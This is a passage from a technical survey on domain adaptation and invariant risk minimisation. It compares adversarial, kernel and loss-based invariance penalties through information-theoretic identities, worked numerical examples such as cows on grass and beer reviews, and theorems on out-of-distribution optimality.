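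An alternative is the outer product, which multiplies every feature by every entry of the label vector. If the label is known, this places the features in a separate block of inputs for each class, so a linear discriminator can learn separate weights for each class. *IDAL* (2025) notes that the number of inputs can become very large. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the discriminator has more than two million inputs.

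### Predicted labels

In domain adaptation the target environment has no labels, so the discriminator has to use predictions instead. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced the best-known version, CDAN, which gives the discriminator both the features and the classifier's predicted probabilities. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (Ito, Tanji and colleagues, 2026) uses CDAN to classify quantum states from measurements. Its discriminator is a single linear layer that receives the outer product of the features and probabilities.

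Giving the discriminator predicted probabilities instead of true labels changes the game. The predictions are computed from Φ, so they add no information to it, whereas Φ does not determine the true labels. A discriminator of unlimited capacity could therefore ignore the predictions, and the game would again enforce marginal invariance, with the same problems when label frequencies differ. Any benefit from the predictions must come from directing a discriminator of limited capacity towards differences within classes.

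Prediction errors also mix the classes. Suppose a classifier trained in country A recognises all 25 of B's cows but also labels 15 of B's 75 camels as cows. The discriminator then compares A's cows with a group from B that is 37.5% camels. It can separate the two groups because of the camels, so training moves those camels' features closer to those of A's cows. In the next round, the classifier labels them as cows with more confidence. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, describes this feedback and identifies confident false detections as especially dangerous because they are likely to become training labels.

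One variant of CDAN gives uncertain examples less weight, using the factor 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction in nats. An example has a weight of 2 if its prediction is fully certain, 1.5 if the prediction is split evenly between two classes, and 1.1 if it is split evenly among ten. The adjustment is mild, and it doesn't reduce the weight of examples that are confidently misclassified.

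Another option is to discard uncertain predictions. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) shows that a stricter threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer examples and changes the class proportions. It also shows that prediction errors can make the predicted label frequencies differ between environments even when the true frequencies are equal.

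### Kernel distances

A kernel distance compares two distributions without training a discriminator. The kernel k measures the similarity of two feature vectors. Within class y, the squared distance between environments A and B is the average similarity of two examples from A, plus the average similarity of two from B, minus twice the average similarity of one from each.

Suppose a kernel equals 1 if two pictures have the same background and 0 otherwise. If cows stand on grass in 80% of pictures from A and 90% from B, the kernel averages 0.68 over pairs within A, 0.82 within B and 0.74 between A and B. The squared distance is 0.68 + 0.82 − 1.48 = 0.02. Summing such distances over classes gives a penalty that ordinary gradient descent can minimise, without alternating updates or the risk of an undertrained discriminator.

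The drawback of a kernel is that it is chosen in advance, whereas a discriminator can learn which differences to look for. A linear kernel detects only differences in average features. The estimates also need several examples of each class from each environment. Ganin and colleagues' batches hold 64 examples from each environment, so a task with 30 classes would have only about two per class from each.

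Kernel methods also depend on predicted labels when true ones are missing. A theorem in *CPDA* (2026), a method for time series, shows that if the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by η on average, summed over classes, the squared distance changes by at most a constant times κη, where κ is the kernel's largest value. Confident predictions that are wrong 10% of the time can give η = 0.2. The theorem applies to a given set of predictions and does not cover the feedback between wrong labels and later training. Estimates also become unreliable for classes with few confident predictions, so *HADUA* (2026), a method for recognising emotions, adjusts the predicted labels to make the classes more balanced. This could introduce new errors if the classes really are unbalanced.

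### Comparing losses within a class

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, compare losses instead of features. Let Z be a spurious attribute, such as the background. For each class, their penalty finds the two values of Z with the largest gap in average loss, and then averages these gaps over the classes:

CSV(f) = E_Y[ max over z₁ and z₂ of (E[loss | Y, Z = z₁] − E[loss | Y, Z = z₂]) ].

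CSV stands for conditional spurious variation. It is zero if the model's output is independent of Z given the label. The converse is false, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of outputs. If Z is the environment, the independence condition is label-conditioned invariance of the model's output.

The maximum over pairs still makes this a minimax problem, but the inner player needs no network. Yi and colleagues smooth the maximum by giving each pair a weight proportional to e^(gap/ρ). If cows have an average loss of 0.2 on grass and 1.0 on sand, the pair with the gap of 0.8 gets 99.9% of the weight when ρ = 0.1 and 48% when ρ = 1. The algorithm uses a moving average of the gaps because small batches make them noisy. Under smoothness assumptions, the bound on the squared gradient of the smoothed objective shrinks at the rate T^(−2/5) over T steps, so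 reducing it by a factor of four takes 32 times as many steps. This guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small, which may not be a good solution.

The method requires Z for every training example. When Z is missing, Yi and colleagues replace the gap between groups with the difference between the highest and lowest individual losses in each class. A single mislabelled picture can determine that difference.

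To estimate the gaps, they sampled every combination of label and attribute equally often. This helps a lot by itself, so they compared their method with ERM using the same sampling. On four image and text benchmarks, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 0.7 to 6.8 percentage points.

### Matching the average output

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) propose a condition called MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". It requires only that the model's average output given the label, E[o | y], where o is the output and y the label, be the same in every environment. This is a weak form of label-conditioned invariance because it doesn't constrain how outputs vary around that average.

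They propose MRI because they consider IRM too indirect. With squared error, IRM requires E[y | o] = o in each environment, so E[y | o] is the same across environments only because it must equal o in each one. IRMv1 replaces this requirement with a single condition on averages, E[oy] = E[o²]. Because E[o²] can differ between environments, satisfying this equation in all of them no longer implies that anything is the same across them. MRI-v1, the simplified version of MRI, compares environments directly by requiring E[oy] to be equal in all of them.

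In Huh and Baidya's regression example, the label y is an orientation. The shape in an image matches the label 75% of the time and is otherwise random. The texture matches it 100% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. If the output o is a × shape + b × texture, E[oy] is 0.75a + b in the first environment and 0.75a + 0.8b in the second. MRI-v1 requires these to be equal, so b must be zero. IRMv1's equations have four solutions. One is the correct predictor, with a = 0.75 and b = 0, and another always outputs zero. The other two use the texture, and the one with a = 0.67 and b = 0.24 has a lower training error than the correct predictor, 0.29 against 0.44. An algorithm that solved IRMv1 perfectly would therefore return that solution. If the texture were random, that solution's error would rise to 0.50, while the correct predictor's would still be 0.44.

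The argument extends to any linear predictor. With d spurious features, each additional environment adds an equation that the weights on those features must satisfy. If there are more than d environments and their values of E[feature × y] are not degenerate, the only solution sets all the spurious weights to zero. This guarantee assumes that the distribution of the label and its relation to the invariant features are the same in every environment.

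In the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the label distribution changes between environments. The average of X₁ given Y is Y/2 in both environments, and the average of X₂ given Y is Y. Every linear predictor, including the one ERM chooses, therefore satisfies the full MRI condition. MRI-v1 is instead too restrictive. The average of Y² is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so a linear predictor can have the same E[oy] in both only if E[oy] is zero. The lowest-error linear predictor that meets this condition always outputs zero.

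Huh and Baidya's criticism applies to IRM with a restricted test, not to predictive invariance itself. It does not apply to Invariant Rationalization if the adversary is flexible enough. IRMv1's poor results in their experiments are also partly due to how it was optimised. On digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in testing, IRMv1 reached 23% test accuracy with the usual penalty and 66% with the augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces constraints more reliably. MRI-v1 reached 65% with the same method.

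### Capacity, steps and rare classes

Ganin and colleagues require the discriminator to have access to at least every function available to the label predictor, the same minimum capacity that FAIR sets for its adversary. Otherwise the label predictor could use a difference between environments that the discriminator cannot detect. Most of their image experiments use a discriminator with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice they call arbitrary. A linear discriminator takes less computation and is less likely to overfit, but it cannot separate two environments whose features have the same average but a different spread.

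A discriminator can also be so accurate that Φ receives almost no signal about how to change. When it assigns a probability of 0.999 to the correct environment, the gradient of its loss with respect to its final score is only 0.001. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) identifies these vanishing gradients as a weakness of gradient reversal. Ganin and colleagues mention a remedy from generative adversarial networks, which is to train Φ on a different loss whose gradient stays large here.

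The number of discriminator steps per update affects this balance. Gradient reversal updates every part once per batch, whereas FAIR takes three adversary steps for each predictor step. More steps bring the discriminator closer to the best reply assumed in the theory, but they take more computation and increase the risk of vanishing gradients. Ganin and colleagues keep one step but introduce the penalty on Φ gradually, raising its weight λ from 0 to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. The discriminator trains at full strength throughout.

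A discriminator may fail during training because it has not kept up with changes in the representation, even if the representation still differs between environments. A better check is to train a new classifier on the finished representation and measure its error ε on held-out examples. Ganin and colleagues report 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Their training lowered this value on product reviews, but they used linear classifiers for the check, so nonlinear differences could have remained.

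Neither weighting nor separate discriminators can make up for a lack of data on rare classes. If one of ten classes makes up 0.5% of an environment, Li and colleagues' formula gives each of its examples a weight of 20, and a few unusual pictures can dominate the gradient. If the class is absent from an environment, the weight is undefined and there is no distribution to match. Yi and colleagues assume that every combination of label and attribute occurs at least once, and suggest generating synthetic examples of any missing combination.

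## When the penalty is zero, and what that does and does not show

The adversaries in these games are networks of limited size, so a penalty of zero may mean only that the adversary missed the dependence on the environment. To set this problem aside at first, suppose that the data are unlimited and that the adversary can represent any function of its inputs and minimises the log loss (cross-entropy). Each penalty then equals a mutual information, which is easy to calculate for small examples. From here on, entropies and losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

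### The penalties against a perfect adversary

The derivations all use the fact that a model predicting A from B has an expected log loss of H(A | B) plus K, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of A given B and the model's. K is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct.

In Chang and colleagues' game, the shared predictor has the loss L_i = H(Y | Φ) + K_i, and the adversary, which also sees the environment, has the loss L_e = H(Y | Φ, E) + K_e. The gap between them is:

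L_i − L_e = I(Y; E | Φ) + K_i − K_e.

When both predictors are optimal, the gap between their losses equals the mutual information. With imperfect predictors, the gap can be too small because the adversary is poorly trained, which hides dependence on the environment. It can also be too large because the shared predictor is poorly trained, which makes an invariant representation look unstable.

A discriminator that predicts the environment from Φ has the loss H(E | Φ) + K_D = H(E) − I(Φ; E) + K_D. Φ cannot change H(E), so raising the loss of a perfect discriminator lowers I(Φ; E). If the discriminator also receives the label, its loss is H(E | Y) − I(Φ; E | Y) + K_D, and the same argument gives the penalty I(Φ; E | Y). *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) describes this class-conditional objective equivalently as maximising the entropy of the environment given the label and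 the representation. An imperfect discriminator can only understate the dependence, because K_D is never negative.

Li and colleagues use a separate discriminator for each class. With M environments, the highest value the discriminator for class j can reach is M(I_j − log M), where I_j is the mutual information between Φ and the environment within that class when all environments are equally common. The sum of these values over classes counts rare and common classes equally, whereas I(Φ; E | Y) weights classes by frequency. If every class occurs in every environment, both penalties reach their minimum for the same representations.

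*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that I(Φ; E | Y) is zero exactly when label-conditioned invariance holds across the environments in which each label occurs. For example, an environment without cows places no constraint on how Φ represents cows.

FAIR uses squared error instead of log loss. Let m_e be the average of Y in environment e given the variables that g uses. The adversary f⁽ᵉ⁾ sees only those variables, so averaging over Y turns its score into the average of (m_e − g)f⁽ᵉ⁾ − ½(f⁽ᵉ⁾)². Completing the square gives:

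½(m_e − g)² − ½(f⁽ᵉ⁾ − (m_e − g))².

The adversary's best reply, m_e − g, makes the second term zero. The penalty, as Gu and colleagues derive it, is therefore half the squared distance between the predictor and each environment's own conditional average:

J(g) = ½ Σₑ Eₑ[(g − m_e)²].

The penalty depends on the predictor as well as the variables it uses. In Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, the predictor X₁ has a penalty of zero, but ½X₁, which uses the same invariant variable, has a penalty of 3.75. Whether J = 0 identifies the right variables depends on FAIR's identification condition, a separate assumption about how the environments differ.

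### An identity that links the three penalties

The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of splitting what the representation and the label together reveal about the environment. One can count the label first and then what Φ adds, or Φ first and then what the label adds. Both give I(Φ, Y; E), so:

I(Φ; E | Y) + I(Y; E) = I(Φ; E) + I(Y; E | Φ).

The term I(Y; E) measures label shift. It is a property of the data, so training cannot change it.

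Research on fairness uses the same three penalties, with a protected group in place of the environment. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) breaks them down further:

- I(Φ; E | Y) = I(Y; Φ | E) − I(Y; Φ) + I(Φ; E)
- I(Y; E | Φ) = I(Y; Φ | E) − I(Y; Φ) + I(Y; E)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the identity again. The first two terms on the right compare how much information Φ contains about the label within environments and in the pooled data. The last term depends on Φ only in the first line, so changing Φ can affect the label-conditioned penalty through all three terms but the predictive penalty only through the first two.

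If there is no label shift, the identity becomes I(Φ; E | Y) = I(Φ; E) + I(Y; E | Φ). Neither term on the right can be negative, so label-conditioned invariance holds exactly when marginal and predictive invariance both hold. The background in the first cow and camel example satisfies marginal invariance, so its other two penalties are equal, at 0.010 nats each. Now consider a representation that combines a perfect shape detector with the camera's brand, which differs between countries but is unrelated to the animal. Its predictive penalty is zero, but its other two penalties are positive and equal. A label-conditioned adversary would therefore push training to discard the brand, although keeping it does not harm prediction.

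Label shift makes it harder to satisfy two conditions together:

| Two conditions required together | Without label shift | With label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive and marginal | Possible; the third follows | Impossible |
| Predictive and label-conditioned | Possible; the third follows | Only if some feature value rules out some label |
| Marginal and label-conditioned | Possible; the third follows | With two labels, only if Φ is unrelated to the label |

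The first row follows from the identity, since the predictive and marginal penalties must add up to at least I(Y; E). *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) states a similar result for fairness, that at least one of the three gaps is positive if the prediction and the true label together carry any information about the group.

For the second row, suppose every label is possible at every feature value. The two conditions fix P(Φ | Y) and P(Y | Φ) across environments, and by Bayes' rule their ratio equals Pₑ(Φ)/Pₑ(Y). Summing this ratio over all feature values gives 1/Pₑ(Y), so the label frequencies must be fixed too. This argument does not apply to a perfect shape detector, because each shape rules out one of the animals.

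For the third row, label-conditioned invariance means that the distribution of Φ in each environment is a mixture of two fixed distributions, one for cows and one for camels. If the proportion of cows changes between environments but the overall distribution of Φ does not, the two distributions must be identical, so Φ is useless for telling the animals apart.

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) tested the three penalties on coloured digits. The label indicates, with some noise, whether a digit is low or high, and colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. Colour and digit are all that matters in these pictures, so Federici and colleagues could calculate the mutual informations and minimise them directly, without an adversary.

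In the original version of the task, both the predictive and the label-conditioned penalty reduced the test loss. In a second version, the environment also changed how often each digit appeared, and only the predictive penalty worked. In a third, the environment changed the label frequencies but not the digit's distribution given the label, and no representation of these pictures could bring the predictive penalty to zero. Only the label-conditioned penalty removed the error from changed relations without discarding everything in the picture.

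The trained methods did not always match these results. Training with IRM's objective ended far from the best solution in both modified versions, even where the predictive penalty itself worked. In the third version, training with a label-conditioned discriminator was unstable and lowered the test loss only with difficulty. So even with a suitable penalty, the practical approximation could fail.

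### The beer example in numbers

Chang and colleagues' beer example shows how these penalties can give different results. X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and each effect matches its cause 90% of the time. The two environments are equally common here and differ only in how often X₁ = 1.

Y equals 1 with probability 0.5 in the first environment, 0.58 in the second and 0.54 in the pooled data. The label shift is:

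I(Y; E) = H(0.54) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.58)] = 0.68994 − 0.68672 = 0.00322.

H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The same calculation gives 0.00506 for I(X₁; E) and 0.00206 for I(X₂; E). The predictive penalty for X₁ and the label-conditioned penalty for X₂ are both zero, and the two remaining values follow from the identity.

The table gives the penalties in thousandths of a nat. Its last column shows the loss if X₂ later agrees with Y only 10% of the time and nothing else changes.

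| Φ | Predictive | Label-conditioned | Marginal | Loss in training (nats) | Loss after the change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1.835 | 5.059 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| X₂ | 1.166 | 0 | 2.058 | 0.324 | 2.07 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 1.835 | 5.059 | 0.179 | 0.966 |
| A constant | 3.224 | 0 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 |

The predictive penalty for X₂ alone is the 0.0017-bit gap calculated earlier, or about 0.0012 nats. Chang and colleagues take X₂'s failure on this test as evidence that the invariance constraint screens it out.

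They compare the features one at a time, but the probabilities they give also determine the penalty when Φ contains both. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Y given X₁ and X₂ is proportional to P(Y | X₁) × P(X₂ | Y). Neither factor changes between the environments, so the pair's predictive penalty is exactly zero.

The pair also has a lower loss than X₁ alone. The two features agree in 82% of cases, and Y then has their shared value with probability 0.988. In the other 18% they disagree, and Y is equally likely to take either value. The expected loss is 0.82 × 0.0659 + 0.18 × 0.6931 = 0.179, against 0.325 for X₁. The pair therefore has a lower objective at every penalty weight λ. Only the method's limit on the length of the selected passage could still exclude X₂.

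If X₂ then changes so that it agrees with Y only 10% of the time, the features disagree in 82% of cases. In the remaining 18% they agree with each other, but they are wrong half the time, with a stated confidence of 0.988. The loss rises to:

0.82 × 0.6931 + 0.09 × 0.0123 + 0.09 × 4.4067 = 0.966.

This is worse than always predicting 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693. The pair's prediction always either agrees with X₁ or favours neither label. Its loss is high because it discards most of the information in X₁ and is too confident in the rest.

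The label-conditioned game does no better in this example. X₂ has both a lower loss and a lower penalty than X₁, so the game favours X₂ over X₁ at any λ. It also favours X₂ over the pair once λ exceeds about 79, so a very strong penalty would select the feature that does worst after the change. Both games treat the relation between Y and X₂ as reliable because it did not vary in training.

The result would differ if the environments had changed that relation. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) considers a spurious feature that both the label and the environment influence. Such a feature is called a collider, and knowing its value makes its causes informative about each other. If Φ includes X₂, knowing which environment a review came from indicates how reliably X₂ predicts Y. The causal feature then passes the predictive test alone but fails it when combined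 with X₂.

Suppose X₂ agrees with Y 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. The pair's predictive penalty is then 0.0052 nats and its loss is 0.221. With h(t) = t, the objective is lower for X₁ alone only if λ exceeds about 20. The environments now provide evidence that X₂ is unstable, but λ must still be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the accuracy that X₂ adds.

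### Zeros that say little about the feature

The beer example shows that a zero penalty can mislead when the training environments never vary the relevant relation. Adding more environments doesn't necessarily help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a family of environments that changes continuously with a number θ between 0 and 1. For θ below ¼, X₁ disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and only the relation between X₂ and the label varies. Above ¼, that relation stays fixed, and X₁ disagrees with the label increasingly often, from 10% of the time towards 100%. Training could include all of the infinitely many environments below ¼ without any sign that X₁ will fail above it.

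Federici and colleagues state the assumption needed to rule this out, which is that only the environment determines whether an example ends up in the training or the test data. Under this assumption, the predictive penalty limits how far the relation between Φ and Y can differ between the two. But the penalty must be computed over the whole population, and during training we can measure it only on the training examples.

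A constant representation always has label-conditioned and marginal penalties of zero, but only because it carries no information. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* warns that a constant also satisfies the predictive condition, which is true only without label shift. With label shift, its predictive penalty is I(Y; E), which is 0.0032 nats in the beer example. IRMv1 does not detect this failure if the constant output is zero, because rescaling zero does not change the loss.

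The prediction loss normally prevents training from producing a constant representation, since a constant predicts poorly. But when the penalty is large, a constant representation can be the best remaining solution. Federici and colleagues note that for some data, only a constant representation satisfies label-conditioned invariance.

A representation Φ can also make the predictive penalty zero by revealing the environment completely. The adversary's only advantage is that it receives the environment as an input, which doesn't help if Φ already contains that information. For example, if the environments are countries and each country's photographs came from a different year, a date stamp in the photographs could reveal the environment.

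In the beer example, let Φ contain X₂ and the identity of the environment. The predictive penalty is zero and the loss is 0.3228, slightly below the 0.3251 for X₁ alone, so this spurious representation has a lower objective value than X₁ at every λ. But the label-conditioned penalty rises to H(E | Y) = 0.690, its highest possible value, and the marginal penalty rises to 0.693, because a discriminator can predict the environment directly from Φ.

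This zero penalty also leaves the predictor's behaviour in a new environment undefined. Kamath and colleagues show that invariance under IRM requires the conditional averages of Y to match only at feature values that occur in both environments. If Φ reveals the environment, no such values exist, so the condition holds however Y relates to the features, and the final predictor is in effect a separate predictor for each environment.

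The label-conditioned penalty fails in the opposite case, when the label determines the environment. If every cow comes from country A and every camel from country B, then H(E | Y) is zero, so I(Φ; E | Y) is zero for every representation, including one that uses only the background. If all cows also stand on grass and all camels on sand, the predictive penalty is zero for the background too. Such data contain no information that could separate the animal from its country.

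### Adversaries that are too weak

FAIR's game shows what IRMv1 leaves untested. Suppose the adversary may use only multiples of the prediction itself, f⁽ᵉ⁾ = cφ, where φ is the model's output and c is any number. Its best choice of c gives the penalty:

(Eₑ[(Y − φ)φ])² / (2Eₑ[φ²]).

With half the squared error as the loss, the numerator is the square of IRMv1's slope. Apart from the denominator, IRMv1 is therefore FAIR's game against an adversary that can only rescale the predictions. Huh and Baidya describe the restriction similarly, saying that full IRM tests every small change to the final predictor, while IRMv1 tests only changes proportional to the output.

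Kamath and colleagues give an example in which this check fails. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. X₁ is Y with its sign flipped 10% of the time in every environment, and X₂ is Y with its sign flipped with a probability β that varies between environments. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25.

Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 0.8 and b = 1 − 2β be the average products of Y with X₁ and X₂. IRMv1's slope is zero if:

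w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

Since b differs between the two environments, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ = 0, which gives the predictor 0.8X₁ or a constant zero, or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331. The second pair of weights makes w₁² + w₂² equal to w₁a and 2w₁w₂ab equal to w₂b. The equation therefore holds for every b, so even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule out the spurious weight.

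The predictor with w₂ = +0.331 is not invariant. When both features equal 1, it outputs 0.956, but the true average of Y is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, it outputs 0.294, but the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Shrinking the predictions would correct the first error and worsen the second, and the two effects cancel exactly in each environment. An adversary that could adjust the two outputs separately would detect these errors.

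Kamath and colleagues compare the losses, measured as half the squared error:

| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, using only X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best predictor with zero slopes | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third predictor has a lower training loss than IRM's, so a method that solved IRMv1's condition exactly would choose it. This predictor does worse than ERM when X₂ reverses. Strengthening IRMv1's penalty worsens the result here because it raises the weight on X₂ from ERM's 0.25 to 0.33.

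FAIR's unrestricted penalty is 0.0077 for this predictor and zero for 0.8X₁, so the unrestricted adversary detects the dependence. But the penalty for ERM's predictor is only 0.00098, so FAIR's objective is lower for 0.8X₁ than for ERM's predictor only if γ exceeds about 50.

This failure occurs only when X₁ strongly predicts the label. If X₁ disagrees with the label between 14.6% and 85.4% of the time, the extra solutions do not exist. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original coloured digits, X₁ disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and IRMv1's condition correctly selects X₁. Huh and Baidya's regression example has a = 0.75, which is high enough for the extra solutions to exist, and the same formula gives the misleading weights they report, 0.67 and 0.24.

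The problem also occurs with log loss. Kamath and colleagues find the same kind of solution when X₁ disagrees with the label 5% of the time and X₂ disagrees with it 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments. They also trained neural networks with squared error on coloured digits that matched the failing example. IRMv1 lost its advantage there and had about the same test loss as ERM. The exact solution would have done worse than ERM.

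IRMv1's penalty can also be arbitrarily small, though not zero, for a representation that is not invariant. *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) examines a counterexample by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which the representation keeps only the invariant features on almost all training examples, but includes the spurious ones in a region where training examples rarely fall. If the region has probability p, the penalty shrinks faster than p².

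Khezeli and colleagues trace the problem to the Gram matrix Gₑ = Eₑ[ΦΦᵀ], which records the size of the features and the overlap between them. Let d be the difference between the shared final predictor and environment e's own best one. With squared error, the excess risk, meaning the loss that the environment could avoid by using its own predictor, is dᵀGₑd. IRMv1's penalty, up to a factor of four, is ‖Gₑd‖². Khezeli and colleagues prove that:

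λ_min × excess risk ≤ ‖Gₑd‖² ≤ λ_max × excess risk,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Gₑ. If λ_min is close to zero, the penalty can be close to zero while the excess risk is large.

The representation (X₁, cX₂) from Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example shows that the penalty can be small when the excess risk is large. If the shared final predictor uses only X₁, then in the environment with σ² = 10, ‖Gₑd‖² is 0.01 at c = 0.01. That environment's own predictor could reduce the squared error from 10 to 0.91, so the excess risk is 9.09. The small penalty does no harm here because the shared predictor happens not to use X₂. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' counterexample, however, the predictor does use the spurious features outside the familiar region.

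Khezeli and colleagues propose IRMv2, which uses the excess risk itself as the penalty. In this example, that penalty is 9.09 for every nonzero c and zero at c = 0. It measures the failure correctly, but its gradient is zero at every nonzero c, so it can't guide training towards the invariant representation. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's smoother penalty to avoid a similar jump.

### Exact invariance with the wrong predictor

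Even if Φ satisfies predictive invariance in every environment, including those absent from training, the risk can vary between environments. Predictive invariance fixes the relation between Φ and the label but not how often each value of Φ occurs. If some values leave more uncertainty about the label than others, the risk can be higher in a new environment where those values are more common.

Kamath and colleagues construct such a case with two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1. The average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature in every environment, so both 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are invariant predictors. The relation between the label and the two features together changes across environments, so IRM has to choose one feature. The predictor 0.3X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between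 −1/6 and 1/3. This loss rises with θ because more examples have X₂ = 0, which gives no information about the label.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ has the lower training loss, and IRM selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, the loss of X₂ approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. Requiring the joint distribution of Φ and Y to match across environments would exclude X₂, because the risk would then have to be the same in every environment, and the risk of X₂ varies with θ. But no representation can meet that requirement under label shift, and Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict even for some problems without label shift.

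Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* with a different test, which needs only one observed environment. They create synthetic environments by reweighting its examples according to the prediction. They assume that Y is a causal function of the inputs plus noise independent of that function's value. The causal predictor then has the same average squared error at every predicted value, so its risk is the same in every synthetic environment.

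An adversary could search all such weightings for the largest change in risk. Yang and colleagues prove that a much simpler comparison is enough, between the overall average error and the average error among examples whose predictions fall below each threshold. Their penalty combines these comparisons and is zero exactly when the risk is invariant under every reweighting an unrestricted adversary could choose.

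Predictors other than the causal one can also have a penalty of zero. In either environment of Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, taken by itself and with Gaussian noise, the errors of ordinary least squares are independent of its predictions, so the regression on both X₁ and X₂ has a penalty of zero. This regression also has a much lower risk than the causal predictor X₁, and minimising risk among the predictors with zero penalty would select it. Yang and colleagues therefore need an additional orthogonality condition to identify the causal function.

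## Theorems that promise generalisation, and their assumptions

A penalty of zero in the training environments implies nothing about a new environment without an assumption that connects them. The theorems in this section differ mainly in that assumption, especially in what can change in the new environment.

### An opponent who designs the test environment

Chang and colleagues prove a result about choosing features before an opponent designs the test environment. As in the beer example, X₁ causes the label Y and Y causes X₂. A third feature, X₃, depends on X₁ and X₂ but has no direct link to Y. The first player picks a subset Z of these features and uses the training probabilities of Y given Z as the predictor. The opponent then picks the distribution of X₁, of X₂ given X₁ and Y, and of X₃ given X₁ and X₂ (π₁, π₂ and π₃), but cannot change the probability of Y given X₁. The theorem is that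 X₁ alone solves

min over Z, max over π₁, π₂ and π₃, of the test loss.

For the proof, fix any π₁ and let the opponent turn X₂ and X₃ into noise unrelated to Y. Any subset Z can then predict Y only through X₁, so its loss is at least H(Y | X₁). The loss of X₁ alone equals this value whatever the opponent does to X₂ and X₃. Since π₁ was arbitrary, the comparison also holds for the worst π₁.

In the beer example, the worst-case loss is 0.325 nats for a predictor using X₁, 0.761 for a constant predictor, 1.064 for one using both X₁ and X₂, and 2.42 for one using X₂ alone. The loss of the predictor using both is highest when the opponent makes X₂ the opposite of Y in every review.

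The result depends on how much the opponent can change the data. Suppose it can only lower the rate at which X₂ agrees with Y, which is 90% in training. Using X₁ and X₂ together still gives a lower loss than using X₁ alone until that rate falls to about 75%, so leaving out X₂ is worthwhile only if the rate could plausibly fall further.

The theorem also ranks features but does not show that training finds the best one. In the beer example, Chang and colleagues' objective gives the pair a better score than X₁.

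### When IRM's solution has the lowest out-of-distribution risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study the training procedure itself. They split the input into X₁ and X₂, and their set of environments contains every joint distribution with one fixed distribution of Y given X₁. They define invariance as full predictive invariance and allow any continuous Φ and w. Every exact solution of IRM's bilevel problem then has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, provided that:

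1. every continuous Φ that satisfies predictive invariance in the training environments also satisfies it in all the others;
2. the training environments together cover all values of X₁;
3. Φ has more dimensions than X₁;
4. for squared error, Y given X₁ has a continuous density, or for cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

The first of the proof's two parts resembles Chang and colleagues' argument. For any predictor, there is an environment where X₂ is independent of X₁ and Y, and in that environment the predictor cannot do better than the best predictor based on X₁.

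The second part shows that a representation can be invariant across the whole set only if it ignores X₂. Suppose Φ takes different values on grass and on sand for one ambiguous body shape. The set contains an environment where every cow of that shape stands on grass and every camel on sand, and another where the backgrounds are swapped. The value for grass always indicates a cow in the first environment and a camel in the second, so Φ is not invariant. Condition 1 then rules out such a Φ in training too, and the best remaining predictor is based on X₁.

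Condition 4 is there because this construction needs a shape that could belong to either animal. The cross-entropy theorem therefore does not cover the simplest version of the cow example, in which shape always identifies the animal.

The guarantee depends mostly on condition 1. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition does not hold in general, and they know of no sufficient conditions for it in their setting. Peters et al. and Arjovsky et al. gave such conditions only for linear causal models. The beer example violates condition 1 because the pair (X₁, X₂) is invariant across both training environments but not in an environment that reverses X₂.

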